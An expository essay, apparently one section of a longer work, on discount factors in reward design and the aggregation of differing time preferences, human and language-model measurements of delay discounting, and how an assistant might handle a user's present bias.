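In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) identify exactly which preferences a Markovian reward can express. They add one axiom to those of expected utility, which requires that putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their values by a number that may depend on the step but not on the futures. They prove that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if a Markovian reward, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step, represents them.

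Engineers may still want a fixed gamma, because standard algorithms use one. Pitis proves that for any gamma below 1, exactly one reward function gives every action the correct value when the agent follows the best policy afterward. That reward function can still give wrong values when the agent follows another policy. In the cliff example with gamma = 0.9, suppose an agent on the high path has not yet learned that it can jump from the middle path to the low one. It values staying on the high path at -30 and moving to the middle path at -20, so it moves down, although the true utilities are 50 for staying and -2 for moving. Large systems only approximate the best policy, so such errors matter in practice.

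### Work and play

Letting gamma vary by state and action does not help an agent whose goals have different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. The agent values a day of play at 0.5 and discounts it at gamma = 0.5 per day. It values a day of work at 0.3 and discounts it at gamma = 0.9 per day. The value of a plan is the sum of its discounted work and play rewards.

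| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. The next morning the agent has the same options with the same values, so the best plan is again to play today and work from tomorrow on. An agent that replans every day plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

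This is the naive policy from the gym example, but here a sophisticated policy does no better unless it can depend on past behaviour. Today's choice does not affect tomorrow's options, and play adds 0.5 today while work adds 0.3, so playing now is better whatever the agent expects to do later. The agent therefore plays every day, even though each day it values always working at 3 and always playing at 1.

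### Why no Markovian reward works

Pitis proves that the problem is general. If the combined reward is Markovian, the following conditions cannot all hold:

- The agent's overall preferences, and those of each objective, satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
- The overall preferences are time-consistent.
- If two prospects are equally good for every objective, the agent is indifferent between them (Pareto indifference).
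- At least two objectives that count towards the total have different discount factors.

The proof combines two results. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, expected utility and Pareto indifference make the overall value a weighted sum of the objectives' values, apart from a constant. By the 2019 result, a time-consistent agent with Markovian preferences also has an overall reward R and an overall discount factor gamma for each action. With two objectives, whose weights are w1 and w2, this gives two expressions for the value of an action followed by some plan:

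w1·(R1 + gamma1·V1') + w2·(R2 + gamma2·V2') = R + gamma·(w1·V1' + w2·V2')

Here V1' and V2' are the plan's values for the two objectives from the next step onwards, and R absorbs the constant. Rearranging gives

w1·(gamma1 - gamma)·V1' + w2·(gamma2 - gamma)·V2' = R - w1·R1 - w2·R2.

The right side does not depend on the plan. If the available plans can change V1' and V2' independently, the left side stays constant only when both brackets are zero. That requires gamma1 = gamma2, which contradicts the last condition.

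The work-and-play table shows the same contradiction in numbers. Suppose a day of play has an overall reward R and an overall discount factor gamma. Playing today and then always working gives 3.20 = R + 3.00·gamma. Playing for two days and then always working gives 3.18 = R + 3.20·gamma, because the plan from tomorrow onwards is worth 3.20. These two equations give gamma = -0.1. But always playing gives 1.00 = R + 1.00·gamma, which combined with the first equation gives gamma = 1.1.

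A designer might respond by giving up expected utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* considers an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Its designer could maximise one reward while requiring a minimum expected amount of another. Such goals can violate independence because an option that falls below the minimum on its own may meet it as part of a gamble, which can reverse the ranking of two options. Such rules are common in engineering, but they give up a basic form of coherence and don't specifically address time.

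### Adding memory

Pitis instead drops the requirement that the combined reward be Markovian. The agent stores one extra number for each objective. Each number starts at 1, and after every step the agent multiplies it by that objective's discount factor. The combined reward is the sum of the objectives' rewards, each multiplied by its weight and its stored number.

In the example, a day of play is worth 0.5 on the first day, 0.25 on the second and 0.125 on the third. A day of work is worth 0.30, 0.27 and 0.243. Play is worth more on the first day and work on every later day, so the agent plays once and then works, as it originally planned, and gets the full 3.20. Once the stored numbers are part of the state, the reward again depends only on the current state and action, and ordinary algorithms apply. If every discount factor is constant, the agent only needs a clock. The method of Moghimi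 and colleagues does the same by shrinking the weight on each gamma as time passes.

Under this solution, the first day's preferences override all later ones, a problem Pitis discusses as first-period dictatorship. After ten days, play's stored number has shrunk to about 1/357 of work's, so a day of play would have to be worth about 107 points to replace a day of work worth 0.3. The agent keeps its plan, but a person who had to live by it would probably object on day ten.

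As a compromise, Pitis considers "historical discounting", which lets the influence of the past fade. For example, with work's number held at 1, play's number is multiplied by 5/9 each day and then moves a fifth of the way back towards 1. Play's number is 1 on the first day, 0.64 on the second and 0.49 on the third, and it settles at 0.36. The agent prefers play whenever the number is above 0.6, so it plays for two days and then works. On day ten, it would choose a day of play worth 0.9 over work. But the agent had planned to play for only one day, so playing for two breaks its plan and earns it 3.18 instead of 3.20. If the number moved back more than two fifths of the way each day, the agent would play forever again. The designer has to choose how much time consistency to give up so that later preferences count for more.

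### Groups with different degrees of patience

Economists found the same difficulty in groups, which can be time-inconsistent even when each member is time-consistent. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a household of two people, Constantine and Patience, who get the same enjoyment from any reward but discount exponentially with different factors, 0.5 and 0.8 per day. They choose whatever gives the largest sum of their two values. Ten points today are worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the household, and 15 points tomorrow are worth 15·(0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both rewards are a day further away, the values are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15.

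If each person in a population discounts exponentially, and their discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the population as a whole discounts hyperbolically. This is because averaging their exponential curves produces a hyperbolic one, as in the previous section.

Averaging the discount factors themselves fails in a different way. Jackson and Yariv imagine one person with a factor of 0, another with a factor of 1, and a planner who uses 0.5. A change adds 1 point now, takes away 6 at the next step and adds 6 at the one after. The first person counts only the immediate point and the second counts all steps equally, so each gains 1 point. The planner calculates 1 - 3 + 1.5 = -0.5 and rejects a change that both people want.

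Jackson and Yariv prove that this happens with any compromise factor. A smooth collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent in their sense must use one member's discount factor. If no two members have the same factor, the function must represent only that member's preferences. Their result applies to known streams of consumption that everyone shares, whereas Pitis's result also covers uncertain outcomes and requires only Pareto indifference.

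Majority voting does not avoid the problem. The example now includes a third person with a discount factor of 0.5, and a second proposal that adds 2 points now, then takes away 6, then adds 3.

| Discount factor | First proposal | Second proposal | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | -1 | 0 |

Two of the three prefer the first proposal to no change, two prefer the second proposal to the first, and two prefer no change to the second proposal. The group has no stable choice, and the person with the middle discount factor does not decide the outcome.

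Governments face a version of this problem when they evaluate projects whose benefits arrive over centuries. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, asked 2,160 economists which discount rate to use. Even if each economist believes in a constant rate, the spread of their answers makes the effective social rate decline over time. Suppose half favour 1 percent a year and half favour 7 percent. Averaging their discount weights gives an effective rate of 3.9 percent for a benefit one year away but only 1.7 percent for a benefit a century away. Cropper, Freeman, Groom and Pizer note that the United Kingdom and France have adopted declining rates.

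Whether a declining discount rate causes reversals depends on why the economists disagree. If they disagree because of an unknown risk that the government learns about, its plans stay consistent, as with the gym that might close down. If they disagree about how much future people matter, a government that restarts the declining schedule each year will keep revising its plans.

### Does a group have to be time-consistent?

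Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can be time-consistent without a dictator. Jackson and Yariv take for granted that the group is time-invariant, meaning that it evaluates the future by the same rule on every date. Millner and Heal separate this property from time consistency and from stationarity, which means that delaying two options equally leaves their ranking unchanged. Any two of these three properties imply the third. A group whose members differ in patience cannot have stationary preferences unless one of them dictates, but it can still be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance.

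Millner and Heal prove that the group then has to multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor at every step. This is Pitis's method applied to people. In Constantine's household, his share of the weight falls from 50 percent on the first day to 38 percent on the second and below 1 percent by the eleventh, even though he cares as much about the eleventh day, when it comes, as he did about the first.

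Whether it is fair for an impatient person's wishes to count less over time depends on the case. Millner and Heal imagine twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers. A time-invariant planner would ignore the past and divide what remains equally, giving Ada some of Bertha's savings. Most people would think that Ada has already had her share. Here the shrinking weight on Ada's wishes seems fair, because she has enjoyed what she received in return.

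Their other example is a country that discovers oil and decides in each generation how much to extract. The voters in fifty years will not be the ones who voted at the start, and they will presumably give their own views full weight. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes such decisions better, though they do not claim it is fairer. An AI system that serves an organisation with changing staff is more like the oil case. If it shrinks the weights from its first day of use, it will give almost no weight to the impatience of newcomers, even though they received none of the early benefits.

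Evidence about what people want from a planner is limited. Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. About three quarters of these planners favoured the present, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent by the experimenters' definition. But Millner and Heal object that the subjects made all their choices at one moment and never had to decide, after the first payment, whether to keep to the plan. The experiment therefore tested stationarity rather than time consistency. They also cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, in which constant weights with a single discount factor fit the data badly and weights that shift over time fit considerably better.

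So a group has no general duty to be time-consistent, but the work-and-play example gives a practical reason to care about consistency. The agent that replans does worse than one that always works, even when judged by the values it holds on any given day. For a fixed group that shares a budget, remembered weights are a sensible default. When the membership changes, the designer should decide openly whose starting date counts, and some inconsistency may be acceptable if it gives later members a say.

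### Assigning everyone the same discount factor

Another option is to decide that one discount factor is correct and apply it to every person and goal. This works mathematically because the average of the members' utilities is then time-consistent, respects unanimity and has no dictator.

A single discount factor is hard to justify. The economists Weitzman surveyed did not agree on one. If people differ in patience, a planner who uses a single factor will also sometimes reject changes that all of them want, as in the three-step example. The planner could call their impatience a mistake, which is plausible for someone who regrets every spending spree but less so for an 85-year-old who would rather travel this year than in ten years. There can also be good reasons to use different factors for different goals, since a news summary loses most of its value within a week while a bridge repair keeps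 its value for decades.

A designer can remove some of these differences by describing the goals better. If the 85-year-old discounts the future only because she may not live to see it, the system can model her survival explicitly and then use a common discount factor. The theorem then applies only to the remaining differences in patience, though nobody has shown that these are always small.

### One reward function for many raters

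Developers who train a reward model usually pool comparisons from many people. Jackson and Yariv warn economists that fitting one set of preferences to a mixed population can make the population look present-biased even if every member is time-consistent. The same arithmetic applies to reward models, though extending the warning to them is an inference.

Suppose that half the raters discount by a factor of 0.5 per step, half by 0.8, and all value the outcomes identically. Their average weights at delays of zero to three steps are 1, 0.65, 0.445 and 0.319. Successive steps multiply the average weight by 0.65, 0.68 and 0.72, and this multiplier keeps rising towards 0.8 at longer delays. A reward model fitted to the raters' choices would come close to this average when the options are similar in value, but would not match it exactly because the Bradley–Terry formula is not linear. The developers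 might conclude that the typical rater discounts hyperbolically, although every rater discounts exponentially.

If the developers instead impose a single gamma of 0.65, the model can contradict every rater. For example, a change might add 0.42 points now, subtract 1.30 at the next step and add 1.00 at the step after that. Both groups of raters gain 0.02 points under their own discount factors. At gamma = 0.65 the change loses 0.0025 points, so the model ranks it as slightly harmful. The error is tiny, but optimising a system for the model's scores tends to find such cases.

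A flexible discount function fits the pooled data better but can bring back the work-and-play problem. Suppose impatient raters reward a coding assistant for quick patches and patient raters reward it for cleaning up the code. If the assistant replans with the same pooled weights in every session, it may always patch now and plan to clean up next time.

Most current reward models score one finished response and apply no discounting, so differences in how people discount would matter mainly in long tasks where rewards arrive at different times. To detect these differences, developers would need to record which rater gave which answer and ask each rater about several delays. They could then estimate a separate discount factor for each group of raters and store it in the system. They would still have to decide when discounting starts for each group, and comparisons between responses do not contain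 that information.

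## Measuring time preferences with sooner-or-later choices

Researchers usually estimate a rater's discount factor by offering her a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and varying the amounts until she finds the two equally good. Suppose she is indifferent between $55 today and $75 in 61 days, and each extra dollar is worth the same to her. If she discounts hyperbolically, 55 = 75/(1 + 61k), so k = (75/55 - 1)/61, or about 0.006 per day. If she discounts exponentially, 55 = 75·gamma^61, so gamma = (55/75)^(1/61), or about 0.995 per day.

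Both curves fit this one answer exactly, but they give different values at other delays. For example, $75 in a year is worth about $24 today under the hyperbola and about $12 under the exponential curve. Researchers therefore have to ask about at least two delays to tell the curves apart.

### Questionnaires, budgets and adaptive tests

Psychologists often use a fixed list of 27 such choices, which Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999) used in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*. Each question has its own value of k at which the two options are equally good. Five of the questions show the range:

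| Today | Later | Delay in days | k at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $54 | $55 | 117 | 0.00016 |
| $47 | $50 | 160 | 0.0004 |
| $55 | $75 | 61 | 0.006 |
| $14 | $25 | 19 | 0.041 |
| $31 | $85 | 7 | 0.25 |

Someone who waits in the last two rows and takes the money today in the first three has a k between 0.006 and 0.041. The full list narrows this range by covering nine levels of k, each about two and a half times the one before, with a small, a medium and a large reward at each level. The score is the k that fits the most answers, and the share of answers it fits shows how consistent they are. Kirby and colleagues gave the list to 56 people addicted to heroin and 60 controls, who had a one-in-six chance of receiving one of their choices for real. The average k was 0.025 for the heroin group and 0.013 for the controls, so a reward lost half its value after 40 days for the heroin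 group and 77 days for the controls.

All-or-nothing choices like these cannot separate impatience from the way a person values larger sums. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, let people divide their money between two dates instead. Whatever a person leaves for the later date grows by an interest rate r. If the utility of a payment x is x^a, and the later date has the discount weight d relative to the sooner one, her best division satisfies

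sooner payment / later payment = (d·(1 + r))^(-1/(1 - a)).

When the interest offsets her discounting, so that d·(1 + r) = 1, she splits the money equally. Researchers estimate a from how sharply she shifts money as r changes, and the discount factor from how the split changes with the delay. To test for present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards, they compare budgets that start today with ones that start in a few weeks.

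Andreoni and Sprenger gave 97 students 45 such budgets each. They estimated annual discount rates of 25 to 35 percent and an exponent a of about 0.92, and found no present bias. With an exponent that close to 1, a return 5 percent better than break-even is enough to move about 65 percent of the money to the later date. About 70 percent of the allocations put all the money on one date, so the minority that split it provide much of the information about curvature.

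Fixed lists also waste questions on choices that a given person finds easy. In *A 5-trial adjusting delay discounting task* (Koffarnus and Bickel, 2014), a person chooses between half of a sum now and all of it later. If she chooses to wait, the next delay is longer, and if she doesn't, it is shorter. At the delay D where she is indifferent, 1/(1 + kD) = 1/2, so k = 1/D. Five questions place her at one of about thirty delays between an hour and 25 years. However, a careless first answer sends her to the wrong half of the range, and she has little chance to get back.

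Bayesian designs handle mistakes better. The program starts with a probability for each possible k and an estimate of how noisy her answers are, then picks the question likely to provide the most information. For example, if k could be 0.005 or 0.02, offering $95 today or $100 in 30 days would reveal little, since she would take the $95 in either case. If the offer today is $70 instead, she waits if k is 0.005, because the delayed $100 is worth $87 to her, and takes the $70 if k is 0.02, because the $100 is worth only $62.50. The program updates the probabilities after her answer and uses them to choose the next question. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting using a Bayesian learning algorithm* (Ahn et al., 2020) reported that 10 to 20 questions gave a test-retest correlation of at least 0.95. This shows that the estimates are repeatable, but they could still be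 measuring something other than time preference.

### What people choose

People do show the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting predicts. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) offered people pairs of real rewards and varied the delay to both. As the delays got shorter, 34 of 36 subjects switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one.

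Most such experiments, including this one, compare near choices with far ones without waiting for the far choices to become near. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, asked the same people again weeks later. At least half of them were time-consistent. About half of the inconsistent people still had stationary preferences on any one day, so they changed their minds between the two dates for some reason other than present bias, perhaps because their circumstances had changed. A one-off questionnaire would have missed their inconsistency. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, also measured people repeatedly and found that discounting varied systematically within the same person.

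The measured rate also depends on what is at stake. Thaler (1981), in *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, found this by asking students how much money in a year would be as good as a prize now, or how large a fine in a year would be as bad as a fine now. The questions were hypothetical and the groups small, but many later studies have found the same pattern.

| Amount now | Median equivalent in a year | Implied yearly gamma |
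|---|---|---|
| $15 prize | $60 | 0.25 |
| $250 prize | $350 | 0.71 |
| $3,000 prize | $4,000 | 0.75 |
| $15 fine | $20 | 0.75 |

People discount small gains much more than large ones (the magnitude effect) and gains more than losses (the sign effect). No single discount function applied to dollars can reproduce this table, because it would have to give a dollar one year away three or four different weights. Either the discounting depends on the amount, or the utility of money has a more complicated shape than the method assumes.

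In *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), Ruggeri and colleagues tested how general these patterns are with 13,629 people in 61 countries. They used local currencies and scaled the amounts to local incomes. Besides present bias, the magnitude effect and the sign effect, they tested whether people demand more to postpone a payment than they would give up to bring one forward, and whether people discount a long delay more when it is divided into shorter ones. All five anomalies were common across the sample. Lower-income groups did not differ significantly from others, but people in countries with more inequality and worse financial conditions tended to choose differently. The study is good evidence that the anomalies are not peculiar to Western students, but because the choices were hypothetical, it is weaker evidence about the exact discount rate in any one country.

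### What else the answers measure

A person can take the money today for many reasons that have nothing to do with caring less about her future.

One reason is that extra money is worth less to her the more she has. In the opening example, suppose her utility is the square root of the payment. Then $75 is only 1.17 times as good as $55, and her indifference gives a k of 0.0027 instead of 0.006. The effect can be as large in real data. For *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) gave 253 Danish adults both time choices and gambles, and used the gambles to estimate the curvature of each person's utility. The average discount rate was 25 percent a year assuming linear utility, and 10 percent allowing for the curvature. But this correction is right only if people treat a sum they might win the same way as a sum they will get later. Andreoni and Sprenger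 objected that gambles imply far more curvature than their own subjects showed when dividing money between dates.

Risk affects these choices more directly, because an immediate payment is certain and a delayed one is not. In *Immediacy and Certainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Keren and Roelofsma (1995) offered people 100 guilders now or 110 in four weeks, and 82 percent took the 100. When both payments were delayed by another 26 weeks, only 37 percent did. But when every payment had only a 50 percent chance of being made, 39 percent took the earlier payment when it was immediate and 33 percent when it was 26 weeks away, so the shift toward the later payment nearly disappeared. In this study at least, people seem to have valued the immediate payment more for its certainty than for its immediacy.

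People may also doubt that the experimenter will pay. In *Delaying gratification depends on social trust*, Michaelson and colleagues (2013) found that people making hypothetical choices were less willing to wait for a larger sum when the person offering it seemed untrustworthy. To reduce such doubts, Andreoni and Sprenger split the participation fee so that every student received something on both dates, used the same payment method each time, and gave students a professor's business card in case a payment failed. These precautions may be why they found no present bias. Another explanation is that a cheque in the campus mail is not an immediate payment. For *How soon is now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) ran the same kind of budgets in Nairobi, with payments by mobile phone. They found present bias when the early payment arrived at once, and less of it when the payment came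 at the end of the day.

Borrowing and saving create a deeper problem. Waiting 61 days to turn $55 into $75 is a 36 percent return in two months. Anyone with a credit card should wait, however impatient she is, and borrow $55 if she wants to spend it today. In theory, then, her answers depend on the interest rates available to her, not on her patience. Few people reason this way in an experiment, but their finances do affect their answers. In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) randomly assigned low-income Americans to a survey shortly before or shortly after payday. Those surveyed before payday looked more present-biased about money, but not about when to do a tedious task. Presumably being short of cash made an extra dollar worth more to them that day without changing their attitude to time.

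This suggests measuring discounting with something people experience when it arrives, since they don't enjoy a payment until they spend it. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) did this by having students divide dull computer tasks between two dates, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. Present bias is summarised by one number, β, which multiplies the weight of everything that isn't immediate, so that d(t) = β·gamma^t for every t above zero. A β of 1 means no present bias. The estimates were about 0.97 for money and about 0.9 for work, so students who showed little present bias with money still postponed a noticeable amount of work once it was due.

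With all these influences, the choice of method matters a great deal. The weight that each of these estimates puts on a benefit one year away is:

| Method and people | Weight after one year |
|---|---|
| Kirby questionnaire, 60 controls | 0.17 |
| Price lists, 253 Danish adults, linear utility | 0.80 |
| The same adults, with curvature from gambles | 0.91 |
| Convex budgets, 97 students | 0.74 to 0.80 |

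The first number is extrapolated from a questionnaire whose longest delay is about six months and whose small sums make people look impatient. Even so, the four rows differ so much that they do not look like estimates of the same quantity. In their 2002 review, Frederick and colleagues found published annual rates from minus 6 percent to infinity. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2022) pooled 56 studies in *Individual discount rates* and put the average at 33 percent a year after correcting for selective publication. That is a reasonable summary of the experiments, but it does not remove any of the problems above.

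### Language models as subjects

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, so it matters whether a model's choices between sooner and later rewards resemble a person's. The first tests suggested that models were impatient. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) gave nine models a choice between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years. Only three of the nine passed an initial check that they valued money less the later it came and preferred some money to none, and those three discounted more steeply than people do.

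More recent models look extremely patient on the Kirby questionnaire. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and compared the model's answers with the human results from 1999.

| Subject | k per day | Days until a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
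| Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model | 0.0016 | 625 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 77 |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | 40 |

When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to answer as a person addicted to heroin, its k rose by a factor of 1.6, to 0.0041. That is close to the human ratio of about 2, but the simulated addict was still three times as patient as the real controls.

Qwen3-4B appeared much less patient when Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured it another way. For each of the 27 questions, they changed the later amount until the model's answer switched, up to a limit of 20 times the immediate amount. The median k was 0.018, seven times the questionnaire's estimate and above that of the human controls. Values for single questions went as high as 0.66. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, its answer switched in only 10 of the 27 questions. For example, it preferred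 $31 today to $620 in a week, and one of the reasons it gave for turning down a smaller offer in that series was inflation. A person would need a k above 2.7 to choose $31 over $620, about a thousand times the questionnaire's estimate for the model.

The written reasoning did not explain the choices either. In the role of an addicted person, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later sum was $925. Both times it argued for taking the money today, in almost the same words. The larger Qwen3-8B, in the same role, chose to wait 117 days for the same sum it could have had immediately, on the grounds that waiting would be good for impulse control. A questionnaire score of 0.0025 with 89 percent consistency does not reveal any of this, because the 27 fixed questions never test such offers. Qwen3-4B doesn't seem to have a stable discount function to measure, so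 it would be a mistake to call it patient or impatient.

In another test from the same work, models had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Most prompts stated a deadline for results. When the deadline was one, two or five years, the $20,000 was the right answer because only it could arrive in time. The table shows how often four models chose the larger sum.

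| Deadline | Qwen3-4B, original version | Qwen3-4B, 2507 version | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

In 47 to 53 percent of cases, the 2507 version, a later release that does not reason before answering, chose a payment that could not arrive in time. The rate was near half because the model nearly always picked whichever option came first in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same payment in at most 6 percent of the pairs. The amount of money made almost no difference.

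Of 30 models, only some frontier ones, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly in 95 to 100 percent of these cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models did so by using a crude rule, "under ten years, take the short-term option", rather than by working out what could be delivered. I would treat this claim with caution, since a model that did work it out would show the same jump at ten years, when the larger sum arrives.

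The better evidence for it is that the smaller Claude models became sensitive to option order at 20 and 50 years, but by then both sums arrive in time and no single answer is correct. Varying the date of the larger payment would settle the question.

The order of the options also affects good models when there is no deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year sum in 94 percent of cases when it came second in the prompt and in 17 percent when it came first. It was mostly picking the second option, so an average of 55 percent would wrongly suggest mild patience. GPT-5.4 was less affected by order and responded to the amount, choosing the later sum in 62.5 percent of cases at $100,000 and in every case at $300,000. Turning $20,000 into $100,000 over the nine and a half extra years is a return of about 18 percent a year, so a person who discounts at the experimental average of 33 percent would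 have taken the $20,000.

Reasoning before answering does not reliably fix these problems. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models which reason first obey the axioms of rational choice more often, and that Qwen3-4B then chose between gambles almost exactly by expected value. They also gave it choices with different delays and different premiums for waiting, and fitted the formula

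probability of waiting = σ(b0 + b1·delay + b2·premium),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function that turns any number into a probability. Someone who discounts should have a negative b1 and a positive b2, so that longer delays need larger premiums. For Qwen3-4B the line of indifference sloped the other way, and the model needed less compensation for a longer wait. Qwen3-8B had the expected slope, though it hardly discounted at all over short delays. So a model can handle risk sensibly and still get time backwards.

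A close fit to a discount curve also doesn't show that a model is patient. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a test in which models chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later amount that was as good as $1,000 now. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's results closely and an exponential curve fitted them badly, and hyperbolas fitted better for larger models. The researchers conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but this doesn't follow from the shape of the curve alone. A hyperbola with k = 1 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.016, whereas an exponential curve with gamma = 0.99 per month gives it 0.55. The researchers also excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so the result applies only to the models that remained.

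Developers may not be able to set a model's patience just by asking for it. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be future-oriented or present-oriented before giving them a list of choices between small sums a few weeks apart. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, two models that reason before answering, changed their choices substantially in the right direction. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to think of the future, and grok-3 gave the same answer whatever the instructions. None of the models responded to being told that they were a person in Iran, the United States or Europe, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to simulate raters from several countries.

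Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead changed Qwen3-4B's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They found a direction in the activations that separates short-term from long-term text, and added a multiple of it while the model ran. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one rose about 3.4 times, which would raise a 50 percent probability to 77 percent. A slightly larger multiple made the model's writing worse. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, which seems right, because making long-term wording more likely is not the same as setting k to a chosen value.

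It is also unclear whether a model's own choices predict its advice. In a test of attitudes to losses, Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 behaved differently when it played an elderly person than when it advised one. An assistant's k might therefore be a poor predictor of what it would recommend to a user.

### From a measured rate to a design choice

Even if a developer avoids all these problems and estimates well how a user discounts money, that estimate would be a poor choice of discount factor for the user's assistant. At 33 percent a year, a benefit 30 years away has a weight of about 0.0002, so an assistant that planned the user's pension at this rate would advise her to save almost nothing. Hardly anyone who takes $55 today means that she wants to save so little for old age. She may have a bill to pay, or may not trust the experimenter to pay later. If the assistant models her cash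 needs and the chance that a payment fails separately, it should not count them again in gamma.

The developer can measure the user's time preferences more accurately by asking about the outcomes the assistant will affect. For a scheduling assistant, these are hours of work on different days, and for a health coach, they are effort now and fitness later. Gamma may differ for each, as it does for work and play. Some outcomes will be too distant for any experiment, and for those the developer has to ask the user directly what she wants, or make a judgment and tell her about it.

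Present bias is harder to handle, because even after measuring it accurately we have to decide whether an assistant should copy it. Suppose a user with β = 0.9 and a gamma close to 1 has to file a tax return. It would take 10 units of effort today, and the effort grows 5 percent with each day she waits. Doing it tomorrow feels like 0.9·10.5 = 9.45 units, so she postpones it. She faces the same comparison the next morning, and after ten days the job takes more than 16 units. An assistant that copies her β and replans each day will put the return off indefinitely. One that sets β to 1 and keeps her gamma will schedule it for today, which is also what she would have chosen a month ago.

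In this example, correcting the bias is clearly better for her. The argument for copying it is that the assistant rarely knows whether it has measured β. The people in the payday study looked present-biased about money because they were short of cash, and an assistant that "corrected" them would have held back money just when they needed it most. A change of plan is also not always a mistake, as in the gym example.

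People's willingness to bind themselves shows which of their wishes they want to protect. In *Working over Time*, about 60 percent of the students chose to make their earlier decisions more binding when this was free, but hardly any would pay for it. Those who had shown present bias in their work were more likely to choose it. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered bank customers in the Philippines an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and 28 percent opened one. More people accept a gentler commitment. *Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2004) describes a plan in which employees agreed in advance to save part of each future pay rise and could leave at any time. Of those offered it, 78 percent joined, and their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay in 40 months.

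A sensible default is therefore for the assistant to plan without the bias but let the user overrule the plan. The assistant schedules the tax return for today and tells the user the consequences of each day's delay. If she postpones it anyway, the assistant complies, and if this keeps happening, it offers her a deadline that she can make binding. The assistant can also learn from whether she regrets her overrides. If she usually does, she probably has a present bias that she would like help with. If she doesn't, the estimate of β probably reflected something else, and the assistant should change its model of her instead of trying to change her behaviour.

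## Inferring rewards and discount factors from behaviour

Asking people to choose between dated payments takes effort, and their answers depend on the wording and the stakes. Developers often have a much larger record of what people do, such as which tasks they postpone and which subscriptions they use. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain such behaviour.

To infer rewards from behaviour, a researcher has to assume a behavioural model, which describes how people turn their rewards into actions. In the simplest model, people always act optimally. Another model, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. A person chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(λ·Q(a)), where Q(a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher λ means fewer mistakes. With λ = 1 and two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with returns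 in place of scores. Most work also assumes that people discount exponentially, with a discount factor γ that the researcher supplies.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how much a mistaken reward function matters depends on its use. A developer who only wants to imitate a skilled driver can use any reward function that produces good driving, but a developer who wants an assistant to pursue a person's values in new situations needs one that captures those values correctly.

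### Impatient or uninterested?

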